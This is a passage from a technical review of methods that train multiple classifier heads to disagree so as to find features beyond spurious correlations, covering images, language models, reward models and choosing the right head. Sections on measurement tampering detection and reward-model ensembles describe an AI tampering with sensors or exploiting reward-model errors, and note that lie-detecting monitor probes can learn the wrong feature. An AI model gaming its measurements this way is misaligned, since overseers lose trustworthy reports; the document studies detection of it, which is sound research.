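DiffDiv stops the generator at the middle stage, produces 3,000 images, and trains the classifiers to disagree on them. The images need no labeling or filtering. Scimeca and colleagues used generators trained for 100 epochs on the shapes, 800 on UTKFace and 1,200 on CelebA.

With generated images, the diversity of the classifiers' predictions was almost always within 5% of the level with real images, and typically more than 50% above that of ordinary training. But the table above shows a substantial difference in what the models learned. On UTKFace, real images moved up to 38 of the 100 models away from ethnicity, while generated images moved at most 23. With the DivDis loss, generated images moved fewer than half as many models as real ones on both the shapes and UTKFace, and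 neither kind moved any on CelebA.

DiffDiv also needed more than the source data in these experiments. Scimeca and colleagues tuned the weight on each disagreement loss using real images in which the features did not occur together as they did in the source data, and the method is meant to replace such images. On the shapes, they identified the useful stage of the generator with a classifier trained on all combinations of features. They suggest that one could instead choose the stage at which the trained classifiers disagree most while losing the least source accuracy, which does not require that extra classifier. On the shapes, this selected roughly the same stage.

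Another difficulty, which the paper does not examine, is the mix rate, on which DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all depend. A user who collects target images can try to balance them, but with DiffDiv the mix rate is whatever the generator produces at the chosen stage.

### Disagreement on ImageNet

Nobody has listed the spurious features that ImageNet contains, so it is unclear what a suitable target dataset for it would look like. SED avoids the question by asking models to disagree on the labelled training images that they find hard. It uses the D-BAT loss and multiplies it, for each image n in a batch B, by the weight

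$$w_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\ell_b\Big)^2}$$

where ℓ is the source loss of the models' combined prediction. Suppose that a batch has four images with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7. The average is 0.5, so the three easy images get a weight of 0.4 and the hard one gets 6.8. If every loss were ten times as large, as it might be early in training, every weight would be a tenth as large. The pressure to disagree therefore grows as the models improve, and falls mainly on images that they still get wrong.

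Every training image has a label, so when two models disagree about one, at least one of them is wrong. Relying on disagreement over hard training images therefore makes most sense when the correlation is incomplete. In ordinary Waterbirds, the hard images probably include many of the 240 exceptions, where a bird classifier and a background classifier disagree. If the correlation is complete, no training image separates the features, and the hard images must be hard for some other reason.

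Rubinstein and colleagues trained five models on ImageNet. Each model had two trainable layers on top of the same frozen transformer. They tested the models' combined predictions on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them, and ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DivDis and the D-BAT loss used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R as their target data.

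| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary models with varied training settings | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| DivDis | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| D-BAT loss | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| SED | 43.0% | 48.7% |

DivDis and the D-BAT loss both did worse than varying the training settings. On ImageNet-R, DivDis scored three points below a single ordinary model, even though it had trained on unlabelled images from that dataset. Using target labels to choose the best of the five models did not help. The best DivDis model reached 40.8% on ImageNet-R and the best D-BAT model reached 44.3%.

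One reason may be that the models hardly disagreed. On mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, five DivDis or D-BAT models gave an average of 1.04 distinct answers per image, against 1.09 for five ordinary models. The backbone was frozen, and the two trainable layers may have left little room for a different solution. Rubinstein and colleagues also trained the D-BAT models simultaneously, which Daniels and colleagues describe as unstable. The results are evidence that these methods don't transfer to ImageNet without adjustment, though the original versions might have done somewhat better.

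SED's gains are real, but they may have little to do with finding new features. Its best single model was only about as good as the best ordinary one, so the advantage came from combining models. The advantage also depended heavily on a shortcut meant to save time, which computes the disagreement loss for only two randomly chosen models per batch. With all five models, an epoch took 585 seconds instead of 53, and accuracy fell to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, about the level of one ordinary model. Rubinstein and colleagues remark that random pairing sometimes produces diversity and better performance even without a disagreement loss. Testing SED on both datasets with random pairs and the disagreement loss weighted at zero would show how much that loss contributes.

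A larger set did help here. With 50 models, SED reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.5% and 48.5% for 50 ordinary models with varied settings. But SED had no advantage with a ResNet-18 as the frozen backbone. It scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R, the same as an ordinary ensemble, and was within 0.2 points of it on the other accuracy tests.

Rubinstein and colleagues also used SED to detect unfamiliar images, on the assumption that models will disagree about them more. The version that was best at detecting corrupted photographs classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, and its models gave five different answers to almost every one. It still detected corruption well because its models spread their predictions even more widely on corrupted images.

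### Diverse representations and simpler baselines

Another approach makes the networks' internal representations diverse and leaves the choice of feature to a later step. In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) train two networks on the source labels with a penalty for similar features, within each network and between the two. They then join the two representations and train a new final layer. Their method, DOREEN, needs no unlabelled target data, which is why they did not compare it with DivDis or D-BAT.

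They tested it on Camelyon17 and two other collections of real images. FMoW contains satellite pictures of 62 kinds of building and land use, and iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The table shows two ways of training the final layer. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) fits it to extra labelled images from outside the source distribution. V-REx uses only source images, but requires a record of the hospital, region or camera each came from to keep the loss similar across them.

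| Dataset and measure | ERM with DFR | DOREEN with DFR | ERM with V-REx | DOREEN with V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 95.1 ± 2.0% | 96.9 ± 0.1% | 71.6 ± 7.9% | 78.0 ± 6.5% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 42.0 ± 1.9% | 45.1 ± 1.8% | 33.1 ± 0.5% | 34.6 ± 1.4% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 score | 23.2 ± 0.2 | 24.4 ± 0.5 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 30.5 ± 0.7 |

DOREEN was better in all six comparisons, usually by one to three points. The largest gain, on Camelyon17 with V-REx, was smaller than the spread between runs. The extra labels helped much more than diversity on Camelyon17 and FMoW, where replacing V-REx with DFR improved an ordinary network by 23 and 9 points respectively. The ordinary Camelyon17 representation evidently contained most of the information needed for the new hospital, and labelled images were enough to make it usable. On iWildCam, though, DFR did worse than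 V-REx.

Part of DOREEN's advantage may also come from having two networks instead of one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that ordinary ensembles of independently trained networks do much better on out-of-distribution images than one larger network. One of the thesis's diversity methods, based on projected gradient descent, did not improve on these ensembles, but another, based on how similarly the networks represent pairs of examples, improved on them substantially. A fair test of diversity therefore needs a baseline that is an ordinary ensemble of the same size, which the table for the three real datasets lacks.

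Leng and colleagues did include that baseline on coloured digits. With V-REx training the final layer, DOREEN beat a pair of ordinary networks by three to five points on three versions of the data. In the version where colour always matched the label, no method of training the final layer on source data could find the digit's shape. They had to train that layer on labelled images from the test distribution, and even then DOREEN reached only 56.7% and the ordinary pair 51.5%.

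If target labels are available, training a new final layer can also work better than choosing among the heads. The supplement to *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* compares the two approaches for the gradient-penalty method of Teney and colleagues. On the standard coloured digits, the head chosen with images from the test distribution scored 11.5%, as a classifier that follows colour would. A new final layer trained with V-REx on the same representation reached 65.3%. The representation contained shape information, but none of the 8 to 32 heads relied on it.

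## What happens with language models?

Researchers have tested disagreement losses far less on text than on images. Apart from the original DivDis result on sentence pairs, the direct tests come from Daniels and colleagues. The largest language model they tested, Pythia-1B, has about a billion parameters. There seems to be no published test of DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on a larger language model.

### Contradictions and negation words

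Daniels and colleagues reduced the three classes of MultiNLI-CC to two, so that the classifier only has to recognise contradictions. In the source data, every contradiction contains a negation word and no other pair does. They trained two heads on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, for two passes through the data.

The target data are lopsided. At a mix rate of 0.5, they contain roughly these shares:

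| Target sentence pair | Share | Do the features conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation word | 47% | Yes |
| No contradiction, negation word | 3% | Yes |
| Contradiction, negation word | 3% | No |
| No contradiction, no negation word | 47% | No |

Because non-contradictions with a negation word are so rare, ACE used a single quota for both directions of disagreement, as on CelebA-CC.

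Contradiction and negation are independent at this mix rate, as DivDis requires. But only about 7% of the target pairs contain a negation word, so a second head that copies the negation head adds little mutual information. If both heads are 90% confident, as in the earlier examples, their mutual information is 0.040, compared with 0.222 when the two answers are equally common. This may be one reason the tuned DivDis weight was 64 on this dataset and no more than 6 on any other.

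As on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at all five mix rates. DivDis recovered the two features relatively poorly on the realistic datasets, which include this one, and Daniels and colleagues link this to the fact that it doesn't reward confident predictions. They present the results only as graphs of averages over three runs, so small differences between the methods mean little. The results also can't be compared with the 71.5% that DivDis reached in its original test, because that task had three classes.

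### Real and fake good outcomes

The second test concerns measurement tampering detection, a task for which Roger and colleagues published benchmarks in 2023. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. If training rewards the system whenever all the sensors report success, it might learn to tamper with the sensors instead of guarding the diamond. A detector has to distinguish real successes from cases where the sensors report success but the diamond is gone.

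This is a case of complete spurious correlation. The benchmark's trusted (source) data contain no tampering, so the outcome and the measurements always match. Its untrusted (target) data contain harder cases in which the system may have tampered.

| Outcome | Measurements | In the trusted data? | In the untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | Bad | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | Good | No | Yes |
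| Good | Bad | No | No |

The last combination is missing because the system never tampers when the outcome is good. The outcome and the measurements can therefore conflict in only one direction, which makes the task easier than the image tasks. ACE can apply its quota to that direction alone, so it doesn't reward disagreement in the other. The direction also identifies the heads, because when they disagree, the one that predicts "bad" should be tracking the real outcome. Waterbirds has no comparable way to tell the bird head from the background head.

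The DivDis loss doesn't use this direction and doesn't suit the task at any mix rate. Good outcomes always come with good measurements, so the two features can't be independent unless one of them never varies.

Daniels and colleagues trained language models on two of the benchmark datasets. They used CodeGen-350M, a 350-million-parameter code model, for Diamond in a Vault and Pythia-1B for Generated Stories. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds and chose the learning rate and disagreement weight by validation loss. They set ACE's bound to 0.1, which was close to ideal because the rate of fake successes in the untrusted data was about 10%. Someone with a new dataset would not normally know that rate.

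They compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

- The first baseline trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal representation, to separate good from bad outcomes in the trusted data.
- The second baseline uses the network's own prediction of whether all the measurements will look good.
- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another from all the trusted examples. The idea is that a system that fools one sensor but not another leaves evidence of the attempt.

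The score is AUROC (area under the ROC curve), as in the chest X-ray experiment. Here it is the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The probe for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the first dataset. On the second, it was behind the probe but well ahead of both baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets, even though its loss is a poor match for the task. It did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

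A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many fakes. Suppose the scores of real and fake successes follow two bell curves of equal width, and the detector is allowed to reject 1% of the real successes. It would then catch about 77% of the fakes if its AUROC were 0.985, and about 57% if it were 0.961.

The main argument for ACE here is that it needs less information than the winning probe. The probe depends on failed tampering attempts, where some sensors show the problem and others don't. ACE and DivDis don't use the individual sensor readings and treat the untrusted data as unlabelled, so they might still work against a system that tampers successfully every time. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as working without access to the untrusted measurements. That may be slightly too strong, because methods in this benchmark build on a network that was already trained to predict the measurements,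 apparently on untrusted examples too. ACE could have used some of that information indirectly.

The scores also seem sensitive to the starting network. The probe for evidence of tampering had scored only 0.95 and 0.86 on these datasets in the original benchmark. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in random initialisation and data order explain the change, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results. Since the untrusted examples are harder throughout, the heads could also have disagreed partly by detecting which set an example came from.

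ACE ranks all the examples in a batch, and DivDis estimates mutual information across the batch, but with a large model there may not be enough memory to process a whole batch at once. Daniels and colleagues first ran the full batch without computing gradients and stored the predictions. They then went through the batch again in small pieces, replacing the stored predictions for each piece with new ones that carried gradients. This takes extra computation, but it means memory need not rule out tests on much larger models.

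### Which text features do classifiers prefer?

A disagreement loss has to overcome a classifier's bias toward one feature over another. In 2026, researchers measured this bias for 37 text features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. Their results give some idea of which features would be hard for a second head to learn, although they did not train a second head or use a disagreement loss.

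In one example, a classifier learned from passages of Spanish code and English prose, so the labels fit both "code or prose" and "Spanish or English". When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflict, it classified the passages by language.

The researchers could build valid data for 663 pairs of features. The features in each pair can coincide in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), which gave 1,326 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. For each test, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model and also trained linear probes on its activations, the numbers that make up its internal representation. The main probe used activations averaged over the passage.

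They measured each result by the average log-odds with which the classifier followed feature A instead of feature B on the conflicting passages. They then gave every feature one strength score s, so that

$$d(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

where d is that average. This resembles the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a score of 12 and code a score of 4, for example, the predicted log-odds would be 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of language.

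To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the other pairs, and predicted which feature in the omitted pair would win.

| Result | Fine-tuning | Averaged probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average shift towards a losing feature when the text shows it more intensely | 3.7 | 0.22 |

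The last row is in log-odds, and decisive contests often had margins of 5 to 20. So making every sentence in a passage an outrageous lie, for example, would rarely make a probe track lying instead of a stronger feature.

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A safety monitoring classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn something else that happened to coincide with lying in its training data.

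A simple model explains why the probes were so predictable. Suppose that a passage's averaged activations are a common baseline plus or minus a vector a for the first feature, and plus or minus a vector b for the second. Relative to the baseline, the two source classes are at a + b and −a − b, and a strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along a + b. On a conflicting passage at a − b, its score is proportional to

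$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$$

The probe therefore relies on the feature with the longer vector, much as the linear head in the earlier example relied on the animal instead of the watermark.

In the same model, a second probe would have to give a + b a positive score to fit the source labels and a − b a negative score to disagree with the first probe. If the two vectors are at right angles, a probe that points along b does both. A disagreement loss could therefore find a weak feature if that feature were the only alternative. But if lying coincided with both language and tone, the second probe could satisfy the loss by using tone, and the ranking suggests that tone would usually be easier to learn than lying. Similarly, in the experiments with 100 image classifiers, most of the models that switched away from the easiest feature switched to the same alternative.

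The ranking may not hold for so many features at once, though. When the researchers made six features coincide, probes and fine-tuning agreed less. Even with two features, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.63. Fine-tuning was much more sensitive than the probes to small planted marks, such as a particular word or emoji. The feature that a second head finds could therefore depend on whether the backbone is frozen.

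### Naming the feature, or labelling exceptions

With a language model, one can also state the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. In fine-tuning, this moved the classifier towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where that feature had been losing. The classifier moved away from some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because they had little left to gain. The probes barely changed, because the instruction changed the model's answers much more than its representation of the passage.

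Naming the intended feature in the prompt is an obvious alternative to a second head, and it is much easier than training several heads. Users of diversity methods often know which feature they want, even if they don't know what else coincides with it. No one seems to have compared the two approaches.

Labelled exceptions helped too, but not for every feature. In the example, the researchers could add Spanish prose labelled as prose, then test on English code. Adding one of the two missing combinations was enough to get the other right in 69% of the 663 pairs. It consistently failed when the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. A disagreement loss would use such passages without their labels, so these pairs would probably be at least as hard for it.

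When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs ended with a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. DivDis penalises constant answers, which might help, but this is untested.

### How far can these rankings be trusted?

The probe ranking was nearly identical in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning ranking was similar. The researchers also repeated the tests of safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B. With fine-tuning, all of these features were stronger than before. Harmful advice gained the most and became more competitive, while the others remained fairly weak. Naming the feature worked well at this size even for lying, but the probes again responded less. The weakness of safety-related features in fine-tuning may therefore be partly a limitation of small models.

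A single strength score for each feature doesn't explain all the results. The model learned mood when one class was confident and happy and the other was hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. Sycophancy and hedging showed a similar reversal, and the researchers could not explain either one.

The researchers report that people designed the experiments but AI tools carried out most of them, and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. They are most concerned about the generated passages, because they checked only a sample of them.

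### Reward models and other diversity losses

Several teams have used other kinds of diversity in language models, including some larger than Pythia-1B. None of this work tests whether a disagreement loss can recover a second feature.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes several attempts to make groups of language models better at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. No tested version of the similarity-based method, which had worked well on images, beat groups of independently trained models. A method that rewards different predictions had no significant effect, and neither did two methods that give extra weight to selected words. These experiments measured overall prediction, so a group could have learned a new feature without improving its score. Still, the results suggest that gains on images may not carry over to text.

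A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and the language model then trains to get higher scores. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues added a diversity term to reward models with up to seven billion parameters. Each member of their ensemble adds its own small matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the same fixed network. They found that the members were too similar after ordinary training, so they stacked the adapters' matrices and rewarded a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values, relative to the stack's overall size. If each of two adapters is a single unit vector, this ratio is 1 when the vectors are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

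Zhai and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the differences between ensemble members and lowered the reward for answers on which the members disagreed. They report that this made training less prone to raising the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. But the diversity term compares weights, and networks with different weights can still compute the same function, as the D-BAT team pointed out. The experiments don't show whether any member had learned a different feature.

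Ordinary reward-model ensembles have no diversity term. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain that averaging reduces the errors that members make separately but not the errors they share. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the error variance only to 60% of a single member's, and no number of members can bring it below 50%. They also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because an answer that every member misscores by the same amount causes no disagreement. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of separate LoRA adapters protected against reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors) better than ensembles of linear heads on a shared backbone.

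A team that includes two of DivDis's inventors built the largest reward models with many heads, without using a disagreement loss. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on reward models with two and eight billion parameters. Each head adds its output to that of a fixed random network, which helps to keep the heads different. They acknowledge that this training does not explicitly encourage diversity and that the heads could all become the same.

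The heads differed in useful ways. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the original eight-billion-parameter model scored 94.0%, and a plain average of the 100 heads scored the same. Giving more weight to heads that did well on ten labelled examples from each test raised this to 95.0%, and the best possible weights, chosen with the test answers, gave 97.2%. A disagreement loss may therefore be unnecessary when the differences that matter are in people's preferences. But the same reweighting did not improve results on two text datasets, one of online comments and one of Amazon reviews, whose test data differ from the training data. The team suspects that the new data may have required behaviour outside the range the heads covered.

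## Can the right head be recognised once it is trained?

A method can train an excellent animal head and still fail a user who can't tell it from the ground head. Choosing the right head is a separate step from finding the feature, and it requires extra information because both heads fit the source labels equally well. Many published scores measure only how well the method found the feature, on the assumption that the right head will be chosen.

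### Scores that assume a perfect choice

The best-head scores of Benoit and colleagues and the matched-head scores of Daniels and colleagues both depend on the true labels, so they are upper limits on what a user could get by choosing a head without those labels. Benoit and colleagues defend assuming that the right head can be chosen by arguing that training matters more than selection, because no selection procedure can supply a feature that no head has learned. But a poor choice can lower accuracy substantially. If the bird head is right 90% of the time and the background head 50%, a user who picks one at random can expect 70% accuracy.

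A study of vision transformers shows how much a perfect choice can contribute. The "attention heads" in these networks are not separate classifiers. They are internal components, each of which combines information from different parts of the image in its own way. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, added a penalty that pushes attention heads to respond to different changes in the input. At test time they kept one attention head and switched off the others, choosing the one with the highest accuracy on labelled images from outside the source distribution. These are the accuracies on Waterbirds:

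| Training | All attention heads | Best attention head only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| With the diversity penalty | 83.9% | 88.0% |

The penalty alone added half a point, and most of the 4.6-point gain appeared only after selection with labels. On pairs of digits and vehicles with a 90% correlation, the penalty and selection together raised accuracy from 56.9% to 70.1%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe the results with selection as an upper bound and leave a practical selection rule to future work.

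Combining the heads can, however, give a higher score than the best head alone. When Rubinstein and colleagues trained 50 models with SED on ImageNet, the best single model reached 45.8% on ImageNet-R, while averaging all 50 models' predictions gave 53.8%. But averaging can hurt when one model relies on the spurious feature, as it did with D-BAT on Waterbirds.

### Three ways to choose

Lee and colleagues propose three selection procedures for DivDis.

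The first, active querying, measures how far apart the heads' probabilities are on each target image. If the ground head gives "cow" a probability of 0.1 on an image of a cow on sand and the animal head gives it 0.9, the distance is 0.8. On an image of a cow on grass, where both give 0.9, the distance is zero. Someone labels the images with the largest distances, and the method then selects the head with the highest accuracy on them.

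The second procedure is to label a random sample of target images. This wastes labels on images where the heads agree, but the user can label the images before training and reuse the labels after retraining the heads or changing the backbone.

The third option is to inspect which parts of the source images each head uses. This needs no target labels, but its reliability depends on the inspection method.

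A second head helps with active querying. The usual method is to label the images on which a single model is least certain, and *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails under a spurious correlation. In its two-feature example, a classifier trained on correlated data is confidently wrong across a large region, so the method never selects points there for labelling. Similarly, a head that classifies by the ground is just as confident about a cow on sand as about a camel on sand, so the cow is marked as worth labelling only if another head disagrees.

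In the DivDis paper, finding the better head took few labels. On the pairs of digits and vehicles, one actively chosen label was enough, and about 32 random ones also worked. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using labelled target data. One added the labelled images to the source data and trained an ordinary model. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrained only the last layer, here on a set balanced across the groups. DivDis with four labels had better worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128.

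DivDis needed far fewer labels, but the comparison also reflects its earlier training on unlabelled target images, which neither alternative used. DivDis used its four labels only to choose between two finished heads, whereas the alternatives had to learn the intended feature from their labels.

### Each label is a vote

With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right wherever they disagree. Each label on such an image is therefore a vote for one head, and labels elsewhere don't affect the choice. If the better head is right on a share p of the disagreements, the chance that it wins a majority of randomly chosen votes is:

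| Better head's share of disagreements, p | 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99% |

At 55%, a 95% chance of choosing correctly would take about 270 labels.

When the vote is close, choosing the worse head usually does little harm, at least to average accuracy. If the heads disagree on a share d of the target images, and the better head is right on a share p of those, their accuracies differ by d(2p − 1). With disagreement on half the images, the gap is 30 points when p is 80% and 5 points when p is 55%. The expected loss is about 1.7 points with five labels in the first case and with fifteen in the second, because the user chooses the worse head less often in the first case, where doing so loses more accuracy.

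The same reasoning fits the result with 32 random labels. Suppose one head follows the digit, and the other identifies the vehicle correctly on 75% of images, whatever the digit. The heads then disagree on half the target images, and the vehicle head is right on three quarters of those. About 16 of the 32 random labels fall on images where the heads disagree, and together they pick the vehicle head about 98% of the time. A single label on a randomly chosen image where the heads disagree would pick it only 75% of the time, so the success of one active label suggests that the vehicle head is right more often on the images where the heads differ most.

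The DivDis paper's formula for the number of labels, given earlier, guarantees a correct choice among any number of heads. Its proof has three steps, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best:

1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, limits how misleading m random labels can be. The chance that a head's measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 is at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$.
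2. With N heads, the chance that at least one measurement is off by that much is at most N times as large.
3. If no measurement is off by more than Δ/2, the best head still comes first. Setting $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$ equal to the acceptable failure rate δ and solving for m gives the formula.

The formula is cautious because it treats each head separately and ignores that two heads are often right or wrong together. For a perfect animal head and a perfect ground head at a mix rate of 0.5, it gives 36 labels for 95% reliability, but four are enough. Four labels fail to separate the heads only if animal and ground agree in all four images, which has a probability of 1/16, and a random choice between the heads would then still be right half the time. For the vehicle example, the formula gives about 140 labels. It also assumes that the images to label are chosen at random, so its guarantee does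 not cover active querying.

### When the votes favour the wrong head

Voting favours the head with the higher average accuracy on the target data, which may not be the head that uses the intended feature. Suppose the mix rate is 0.1, one head always predicts according to the ground, and the other identifies the animal with 88% accuracy on every kind of photograph.

| Photographs | Number | Ground head correct | Animal head correct |
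|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and ground agree | 900 | 900 | 792 |
| Animal and ground conflict | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 880 |

The heads disagree on 196 photographs, and the ground head is right on 108 of them (55%). Labelling more photographs, chosen at random, therefore makes the user more likely to choose the ground head, whose worst-group accuracy is zero. That is the correct choice for someone who cares only about average accuracy on these data, but a bad one for someone who wants to recognise animals in a new place.

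Active querying can avoid this problem if the animal head's predictions have low confidence on the photographs it gets wrong, because the largest distances will then mostly be on cows on sand and camels on grass. The problem remains if those wrong predictions have high confidence. Labelling a few images of each conflicting combination of animal and background would also work, but it requires knowing the spurious feature.

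Selection is also limited by the quality of the heads. If two heads barely beat guessing, as some did in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and are right 57% and 60% of the time, a perfect choice yields only 60%. If they disagree on half the images, the better head is right on only 53% of those, so identifying it with 95% reliability would take about 750 labels drawn at random from the disagreements. With that many labels, retraining the final layer probably makes more sense.

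### Weighting the heads instead of choosing one

The later work on reward models by Lee and colleagues replaces the choice with a weighted average. If head k makes $L_k$ mistakes on the labelled examples, its weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

If one head makes one mistake on five labelled examples and the other makes four, their weights are 95% and 5%. With two equally confident heads, this weighting has the same effect as choosing the better one. With 100 heads, it can combine several good ones when a few labels can't separate them. Counting mistakes also limits the damage from a wrong label, whereas with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, one mislabelled example can reduce a good head's weight almost to zero.

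One artificial test used source data with a complete correlation, like those in earlier sections. Each source example had five numbers, either all positive or all negative, and the sign determined the label. In the target data the five numbers varied independently, and a random straight boundary separated the classes. Reweighting the heads worked better than fine-tuning when there were few target labels, but fine-tuning did better as the number grew, because it can learn boundaries that no mixture of the heads provides. DivDis with four labels outperformed other methods with 128, but that advantage might also disappear with enough labels.

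A test on people's preferences between pairs of answers gives a realistic example of that limit. An equal average of the heads picked the answer judged more harmless 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Reweighting the heads with a few harmlessness examples raised this to 57.7%, while a reward model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. Either the heads didn't contain a good judge of harmlessness or there were too few examples to find the right mixture, and the score for the best possible weights would show which.

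### Can saliency maps replace labels?

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes this map from grids of numbers computed in a late layer of a convolutional network. Each grid records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score of the chosen class, adds the grids together, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image.

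On the pairs of digits and vehicles, the map for one source image was enough to tell the digit head from the vehicle head, and maps for six more images showed the same difference. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison by using existing object outlines, such as those in the COCO image collection. A program could then choose the head whose map overlaps most with the animal.

These images are close to ideal for the purpose because the features occupy separate halves and the user knows which half matters. A map shows which part of an image a head uses, but not which property of that part. It would therefore be much less useful for the CelebA-CC task that pairs an open mouth with lipstick, where both heads should use the lips. It would also be hard to separate the colour, size and shape of a single drawn object with a map.

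There is also evidence that such maps can mislead. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to rely on an artificial signal, such as a hospital tag, and others to ignore it. They then showed images containing the signal to both kinds of network and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that marks only the signal. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, and they treat values above 0.75 as high.

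| Type of map | Hand X-rays: network relies on tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps marked the tag almost as clearly for networks that ignored it as for networks that relied on it. The plain gradient marked it slightly more clearly for networks that ignored it. A bright spot on a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a head uses it. When the signal was a blurred background, the maps revealed it poorly even for networks that depended on it.

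Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Those who were not told about possible spurious signals did not reliably reject the faulty networks, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who were told, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty networks, and SmoothGrad maps did not help enough. TCAV tests how strongly a network's answers depend on a concept that the user names in advance.

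These results don't transfer directly to DivDis. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and finding an unknown fault in one network is harder than comparing two heads when the intended region is known. If both maps share the same false bright spots, comparing them should cancel some of the error. Saliency maps are therefore reasonable supporting evidence when the features are in different parts of the image, but they can't confirm that a head uses a meaningful feature.

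Changing the image is a more direct test. To verify which networks relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images without one and counted how often the answer switched to the class associated with the tag. Networks that relied on the tag switched more than 85% of the time, and the others less than 10%. A user could test two heads the same way by moving a cow from grass to sand and recording which head changes its answer. This requires no target labels, but the user must already suspect a particular feature.

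For text, a language model can propose features that a head may rely on. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model batches of unlabelled training examples and asks it for surface patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. Each proposal comes with a short program that checks whether a passage contains the pattern. A second language model then edits passages to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. Such a system could list candidate features for each of two heads, but it would miss any pattern that the first language model didn't propose.

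### Reporting discovery and selection separately

To show what training discovered, a paper should give the accuracy of every head on every known feature, averaged over several training runs.

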